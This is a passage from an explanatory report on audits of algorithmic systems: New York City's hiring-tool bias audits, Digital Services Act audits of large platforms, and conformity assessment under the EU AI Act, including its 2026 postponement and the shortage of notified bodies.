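The employer would publish the 0.92, although women were less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

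### 391 employers, 18 audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how many employers complied by asking 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 with an audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

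The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their software, since coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's output. If two employers use the same program but only one ranks its score above everything else, only that employer needs an audit. Outsiders cannot see how employers weigh the output. Some employers may also have emailed their notices, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications.

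Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the wider job market, and the city had been enforcing the law for only four months. But a longer search also found few audits. Over hundreds of hours, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) found 116, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. The law may not cover much of that software, however.

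### Who publishes a bad result?

The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Either the tools treated most groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse results kept them private.

Interviews with auditors support the second explanation. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. These are recollections rather than a count, and they come from people who sell audits. But employers have a clear motive to withhold a low ratio, because it could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate bring a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues also learned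 of an employer that had removed from its website a report with ratios below 0.8. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it did not answer their questions.

The larger collection looks less favourable at first. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. However, they were counting audits, while Wright and colleagues were counting individual ratios, and one audit contains many. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would often contain at least one:

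1 − (377 ÷ 386)²⁰ ≈ 38%

So most of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies counted different units. The rest could come from the later dates and larger number of audits, or from low ratios clustering in particular tools. Both studies could include only audits someone had chosen to publish, so neither figure describes hiring software in general.

### What the auditors had to work with

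The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also had trouble getting the data they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues. They worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could select convenient data. Access is poor partly because most employers rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules do not settle how an auditor should gain access, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Even Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits, reports problems including data requirements, metrics and the reliability of data in Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

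Missing data can completely change an audit's result. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city does not allow auditors to guess. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. At least 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined lacked this information for some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones.

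Suppose that a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, and that another 30 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio for women is 38% ÷ 40% = 0.95. If all 30 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere between these extremes:

- The tool rejected all 30: 38 ÷ 130 = 29.2%, for a ratio of 0.73
- The tool selected all 30: 68 ÷ 130 = 52.3%, for a ratio of 1.31

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still far too high for an employer to treat a good published ratio as proof of fairness.

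Some audits used no data from real applicants. The city allows "test data" when there is too little historical data, and it sets no requirements for how auditors produce it. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, however biased the tool is.

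Real data can be misleading too. Employers may pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, and a first-time user can rely entirely on other companies' data. An audit on a bank's website might therefore show very little about how the tool treats the bank's own applicants. The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the omitted groups were often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

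Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A central register with a standard format would have made such differences easy to spot, but the city left employers to publish the results on their own websites.

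### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

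These potential violations, none of them proven, concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and how employers had published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The gap is still worrying because DCWP neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, which was available to it. It had also taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, which would have left out any employer that had hidden a bad one.

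For everyone else, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because candidates who receive no notice may not know that software assessed them.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and check that employers renew them every year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because under this law non-compliance could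 be widespread without DCWP having evidence of it.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not allow the department to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. Timko and Schmidt, who report the Comptroller's view, work for DCI Consulting. The firm produced about a fifth of the audit reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues and would gain customers from stricter enforcement.

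DCWP has since become more ambitious. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, became its commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has increased its budget, staff and technical capacity. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

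It is unclear whether the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare and that DCWP had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems. Fines seem to have led many French websites to change their cookie banners, so a few well-publicised penalties might produce more audits in New York. Those audits would still have weaknesses that the Gujarat reform addressed, because the party being audited usually hires the auditor and nobody routinely repeats a sample of the work.

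### Whether hiring became fairer

No published study appears to show that Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues think it is impossible to tell from the published audits whether it has, because nobody knows which employers are missing from them.

Following the same employers over time does not show whether their software became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 counterpart for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and most did not make clear whether the software had changed. A higher ratio in the second year could therefore come from fairer software, different applicants or a different choice of data.

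The law does seem to have changed some employers' behaviour. Some in New York have avoided hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Avoiding the tools removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but recruiters may be biased too, and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

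## Audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission publishes a list of the large online platforms that must be audited every year, so the EU avoids New York City's problem of not knowing which employers need a bias audit. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content, advertising and other online risks, requires these audits. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026.

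### What Article 37 requires

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. To protect the auditor's independence, the law forbids it to:

- make its fee depend on the result
- sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit
- audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty that applies to the platform. The Commission's detailed audit rules, reproduced by EurLexa, allow three:

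- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it used or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- Negative: the platform did not comply.

A positive conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, and a single negative conclusion is enough to make that negative. Suppose that an auditor examines 75 duties, and that each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others:

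chance of a negative overall opinion = 1 − 0.94⁷⁵ ≈ 99%

Even if platforms had only a 2% chance of failing each duty, 78% of them would get a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms, and the conclusions on individual duties are more useful.

Platforms must publish the audit report within three months, according to EUR-Lex's summary of the rules. They must also publish a response explaining how they will act on the auditor's recommendations or why they reject them.

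### Who does the audits, and what they test

Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting instead.

Under the Commission's rules, the platform must explain its algorithms to the auditor and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor then sets criteria for each duty and analyses the evidence, including evidence about algorithms. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must run tests, which the rules on EUR-Lex define as "measurements, experiments or other checks". For example, an auditor could create accounts for fictional 14-year-olds and record which videos the platform recommends to them.

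Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found little sign of such testing. EY compared the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system, which decides what videos to suggest, with YouTube's public description of it. But EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. A check like EY's can show whether YouTube describes its system accurately, but not whether the system recommends harmful videos to children.

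FTI was stricter in its conclusions, but it also had trouble getting evidence. Its report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), says that FTI cut back its planned tests of recommender systems because the experts it needed at X were not available. Some positive conclusions relied on little more than a promise from X. For example, X must share data with researchers vetted by a regulator, but it had not yet received a request. FTI accepted X's written statement that it would respond to one, without seeing any supporting documents.

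### What the opinions show

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the audits favorably.

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
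| Conclusions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The last three rows leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they may not show the steady improvement KPMG describes. In 2024, FTI gave X negative conclusions on parts of its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. A year later, X's new auditor reached no conclusion on those duties, so the negative conclusions dropped out of the count even though no one had established that X had fixed the problems.

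Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025, up from none in 2024. Its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article. A single failure under Article 16, which contains six duties, would therefore count six times.

Some of the changes probably reflect real work by platforms. The share of negative conclusions fell from about 63% to 19% for advertising archives and to zero for recommender systems, but rose from 15% to 43% for telling people what happened to their reports of illegal content. In *The Digital Services Act*, the European Partnership for Democracy and another campaign group compare platforms' own risk reports from the same two years and conclude that there was "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public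 debate.

By 1 December 2026, platforms had published many but not all of the third-round reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and found it non-compliant for the second year in a row. An auditor cannot force a platform to follow its advice, so Pornhub could refuse until the Commission or a court intervened.

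### Duties without a conclusion

Auditors most often declined to reach a conclusion where the Commission was already investigating. For Facebook's first audit, EY reached no conclusion on 14 duties, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. KPMG's figures for 2025 show how this affected some of the most important duties:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
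| Assess risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect children | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| Tell people the outcome of their reports | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were far more willing to give a negative conclusion on the last duty than on the others. It is easier to check whether a platform sent a message on time than whether it took a risk seriously enough.

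The practice of skipping duties under investigation follows a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. This argument is weak, because an auditor can always be missing something, and reasonable assurance does not require certainty. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these duties. EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access was not the reason EY skipped them.

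FTI departed from the industry's position by reaching conclusions on X's risk duties, which the Commission had been investigating since December 2023. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative ones. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group, for the next audit.

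BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) reaches no conclusion on ten duties under investigation. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion for this reason, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram were in much the same situation, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

Changing auditors does not prove that X was looking for a lenient one. AliExpress also changed auditors, and some other EU audit laws require rotation to keep auditors independent. But required rotation applies regardless of the last audit's findings, whereas X chose to change auditors after a critical report. In Gujarat, the regulator's auditors became more honest under a system that stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

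### Comparing auditors with the Commission

The Commission has since reached its own findings on several of these duties, so some of the auditors' work can be checked against them. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA.

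| Duty | Auditor | Commission | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: avoid deceptive design | FTI, 2024: too few safeguards | Breach | Partly |
| X: keep a public advertising archive | FTI, 2024: complies | Breach | No |
| X: both duties, a year later | BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Breach | Cannot compare |
| Facebook: give researchers public data | EY, 2024: no conclusion | Preliminary breach | Cannot compare |
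| TikTok: give researchers public data | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Preliminary breach | Cannot compare |
| Facebook: handle reports and appeals properly | EY, 2024: no conclusion on key parts | Preliminary breach | Cannot compare |

The clearest problem that an audit missed was in X's advertising archive. Platforms must keep a searchable public record of the advertisements they show, so that researchers can look for scams or hidden political campaigns. FTI found that X's archive contained the required information, including who had paid for each advertisement. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found the archive insufficiently transparent and unreliably accessible. KPMG adds that it lacked essential data.

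Timing could explain some of the difference. FTI's audit covered August 2023 to August 2024, and X may have changed the archive before the Commission's decision. FTI and the Commission may also have applied different standards. FTI found the archive impractical to search and recommended improvements, but it treated this as an inconvenience. The Commission treated poor access as a breach. However, they seem to have a factual disagreement about whether essential data were missing.

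FTI and the Commission both faulted X on deceptive design, but for different reasons. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which exposed users to impersonation scams. FTI objected that X had no established procedure for finding manipulative designs. FTI's summary of findings does not criticise the checkmark, so its readers would not have learned that a prominent feature was misleading people.

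There is almost no basis for comparing audit conclusions with the Commission's findings on researchers' access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission's preliminary findings describe burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. By then the Commission had issued preliminary findings on this duty to four platforms, yet no auditor reached a negative conclusion on it in the 2025 round. Similarly, AliExpress's first auditor reached no conclusion on the platform's risk duties, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

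The Commission's findings are an imperfect standard for judging the auditors, because companies can still answer preliminary findings and courts can overturn final decisions. The Commission also investigates platforms it already suspects, so comparing its findings with the audits can reveal auditors who were too lenient but will rarely reveal any who were too strict. The auditors and the Commission have both reached conclusions on only two duties, which is too few to calculate how accurate the auditors are.

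The Commission could require auditors to submit a confidential conclusion on every duty under investigation, and publish it once the case is over. Auditors would then have to assess those duties, and the public could compare their conclusions with the outcomes to see how often they were right.

### Who decides what vague duties mean

Many DSA duties are vague. A platform must act "without undue delay", suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and take "reasonable" measures against risks to society. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) worry, as other critics do, that large audit firms will decide what such terms mean in practice. These firms sell their services to the companies whose duties they would be defining, and have a commercial interest in standard checks they can repeat for every client.

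The first reports suggest a slightly different problem, because the auditors mostly left the definitions to the platforms. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In its Facebook audit, EY copied the text of each duty and added Meta's definition where Meta had one. BDO's report also makes X responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks. Similarly, Facebook's management wrote the criteria for PwC's assessments of its privacy programme.

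Platforms can make a duty much easier to meet by choosing a convenient definition. Meta defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours, and Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders. X's management told BDO that no case calling for such a suspension had arisen between August 2024 and June 2025. That is hard to believe of a network with millions of users, though X may have classed its suspensions as enforcement of its own rules. BDO checked how X's procedure was designed but not whether it worked.

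Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law openly, even if they sometimes disagree with one another. That would give audit firms more influence over what the law means, which is what the other critics fear. But regulators and courts can challenge an interpretation that an auditor publishes and explains, while they may never notice one that it silently accepts. FTI did some of this interpretive work when it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language.

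The case for the audits is that even weak reports contain information outsiders did not have before. In its explanation of the audit rules, the European Commission expected the reports to help regulators and to let the public compare platforms. This has happened to some extent. An audit report made Meta's definitions public, so anyone can now argue that seven violations are too many. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses the reports to compare how platforms let influencers label paid posts, and Scott and Jahangir describe a new searchable library of the documents.

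Whether the audits have helped regulators is less clear. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information by the Commission, 15 of which led to investigations, but there is no public evidence that an audit prompted any of them. The audit reports also do not measure harm, and Scott and Jahangir point out that they do not address whether platforms keep people safe.

The Commission can also define vague duties itself. Its guidelines on protecting children state that platforms should not rely on users to declare their own age, and that sites with high-risk content should verify users' ages. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a public standard that the platform did not write. This makes FTI's second negative conclusion on Pornhub easier to defend, and a more lenient auditor would have to explain why it disagreed.

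## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform to have an outside auditor, but the auditors have few agreed tests to apply. By contrast, the EU's 2024 AI Act relies on detailed technical standards but lets most companies check their own systems against them.

The AI Act takes conformity assessment from EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer must show that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For many riskier products, the assessment must involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor, usually a private company, designated by a member state. The manufacturer normally chooses and pays the notified body.

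### Who checks what

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Both definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text of the Act with this year's changes marked.

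Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers clear instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI systems.

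| Type of high-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Certain biometric systems | Software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| AI in regulated products | Software that looks for tumours in medical scans | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

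A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company that sells facial recognition must have an outside organisation, called a notified body, examine the product unless such standards exist and the company follows them. The company can pick any notified body designated for that kind of system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the software, a public authority acts as the notified body.

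For AI in products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they may still do so only if they have also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendment also took machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules.

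The Act does not require providers or deployers to appoint an equivalent of the data protection officer, who reports to top management and has legal protection against dismissal. A provider must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what, and a deployer must assign human oversight to competent people. Many organisations in CNIL's November 2025 survey had already given the work to their data protection officer. But the GDPR protects officers for performing their data protection tasks, so one who annoys the board by questioning an AI system's accuracy may not have the same protection.

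### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose that a company with 40 employees sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for its customers. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to do the following:

1. **Classify the tool.** The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It exempts tools that only perform narrow procedural tasks, such as converting CVs into a common format, but a tool that profiles people can never use the exemption. This one profiles applicants, so it is high-risk.
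2. **Meet the requirements.** The company looks for risks, such as ranking women lower than equally qualified men. It checks its training data, tests the tool and makes sure a recruiter can overrule the ranking.
3. **Set up quality management.** It writes procedures for testing updates, handling complaints and reporting serious incidents.
4. **Write the technical documentation.** This describes the design, the data and the test results. A company of this size can use a simplified form.
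5. **Assess conformity.** The company's own staff check the quality management system and the documentation, and confirm that the development process matches what the documentation describes.
6. **Declare conformity.** The company signs an EU declaration, adds the CE marking that shows conformity, and keeps the documents for ten years.
7. **Register.** It enters itself and the tool in an EU database, which the public can search, and can then start selling.

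Some classifications will be harder than this one. The Commission has released draft guidelines on them, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Under the EU AI Act, the duties for hiring software fall mainly on the provider, who has the training data and code that auditors under New York's hiring software law often couldn't get. The duties also cover much more than bias. But the provider doesn't need an outside check before selling the tool and doesn't have to publish its bias tests. If the tool selected far more men than women, a New York employer would have to publish the impact ratio. The European provider would record the result and decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable, although an authority could later ask for the documentation and disagree.

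The database should make it easier than in New York to tell which companies comply and which consider themselves exempt. A provider in a listed high-risk area that claims the exemption for minor tasks must still register the tool. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. Researchers will be able to count the hiring tools that providers say are not high-risk and look for doubtful cases, but they won't see providers that ignore the law altogether.

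### The postponement

The company in the example has more time than it expected. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Final adoption followed on 29 June. The rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

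The amending regulation gives two main reasons. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission mentioned delays in designating assessment bodies. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most behind schedule a week before the deadline. A country without the right authority cannot designate a notified body, so delays in naming authorities also delay designation.

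Industry groups and consumer advocates disagreed about the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, reports that telecoms companies wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place, while the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about postponing protection. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did not do a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. The savings estimate does not include any harm to job applicants from biased software that goes unassessed for another 16 months.

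Delay also has a lasting effect, because most systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the company launches its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment. That gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Many other systems may lose the exemption quickly because AI software changes often, but only if authorities notice the changes and treat them as significant.

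The Commission had proposed linking the starting dates to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so another delay to the standards would not automatically delay the law.

### One standard, and very few assessors

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the necessary standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. One harmonised standard is now available, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rest are still in development.

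| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent for comment in May 2026, with publication expected in January 2027 |

The dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. CEN and CENELEC announced EN 18286 in July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it.

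EN 18286 covers Article 17, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation. No harmonised standard yet covers the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15. A company can therefore be officially presumed to have its procedures in order before there is an agreed way to test whether its product is accurate enough. If the high-risk rules applied today, facial recognition companies would have to use a notified body, because the standards that would let them assess themselves don't exist.

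To catch up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October that they would skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first versions may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

Few assessors seem to be ready either. DEKRA, a testing company, says it was the first to receive accreditation for biometric AI under the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, obtained a temporary accreditation in March. Both accreditations came from the Dutch accreditation council. Accreditation only confirms that a company is competent, though Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high-risk biometric systems under AI Act* calls DEKRA "officially authorized". A national authority must still designate the company and notify the Commission, and it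 is unclear how many companies have completed that last step.

A shortage of assessors would matter most for AI in products. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that too few assessors could hinder the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, and the amending regulation makes it somewhat easier. An organisation can now submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. Existing notified bodies for products can also assess AI before they have a separate designation, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence.

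According to the regulation's introduction, this concession lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products apply. But the article only requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Unless the Commission clarifies the point, manufacturers will want an assessor that is fully designated by August 2028.

### How a notified body missed the PIP implants

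Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and regularly inspected the company. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

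A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the CJEU as *Schmitt* (2017). The judgment records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants in that time. The Court held that EU law had not given notified bodies a general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect business records or test devices, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might be unsafe.

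A simple comparison of purchases with output might have exposed the fraud. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of silicone, so it needs 30 tonnes a year. If its invoices for the year show only 5 tonnes of the approved material, most of the implants must contain something else. An inspector who only reads the purchasing procedure and confirms that staff have signed it would find nothing wrong.

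The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and then replaced the medical device rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, a notified body must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. Experts from the Commission and other member states help check whether a notified body qualifies for its designation.

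Stricter rules probably reduced the number of notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices in the EU. There were once as many as 80 under the old directive, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. The *Notified Bodies NB survey* (2025) covered all 51 designated under the newer rules in early 2025. The rules explain only part of the fall, since British notified bodies also lost their status after Brexit. The fall still illustrates the trade-off the EU faces with AI, where it wants assessors to be both careful and available soon.

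Notified bodies will make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI, because this AI follows the medical device procedure. For biometric systems, the AI Act lets notified bodies examine the training data and demand more tests, and it requires them to run their own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. They also carry out periodic audits, but have no duty to arrive unannounced.

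The software equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to submit one version of a model for assessment and sell another. A notified body could catch this by keeping a few hundred test images and running them through the assessed version and, later, a customer's copy. Unexplained differences in the results would show that something had changed. Nobody has to run this check on the CV-screening tool, because its provider is the only assessor.

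### Template documents for small providers

Consultants will probably sell small AI providers the kind of generic documents that the AEPD warned about in Spain. The Act sets no qualifications for advisers, and no outsider reads most providers' documents before the product goes on sale. Doing the work properly may also cost more than lawmakers expected, which would make a €500 set of templates more tempting. Niestadt notes that the Commission originally put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000 but has since said that several of its estimates could be too low.

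Some features of the Act should limit the problem. Far fewer firms will need these documents, because ordinary small businesses such as hair salons are unlikely to sell high-risk AI systems. Technical documentation must also include test results for the specific system, so a firm can't complete it from a template without inventing results. The Commission must provide a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, and notified bodies must accept it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that firms with up to 749 employees can use the simplified form if they stay below certain financial limits.

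Templates are a bigger threat to the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers, must complete one before using certain high-risk systems. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, must produce a template questionnaire for these assessments and may automate it. Deployers can also reuse parts of their data protection impact assessments. This avoids duplicate work, but if management decided the outcome of the data protection assessment in advance, as many of noyb's respondents reported, reusing it would carry that outcome into the new assessment.

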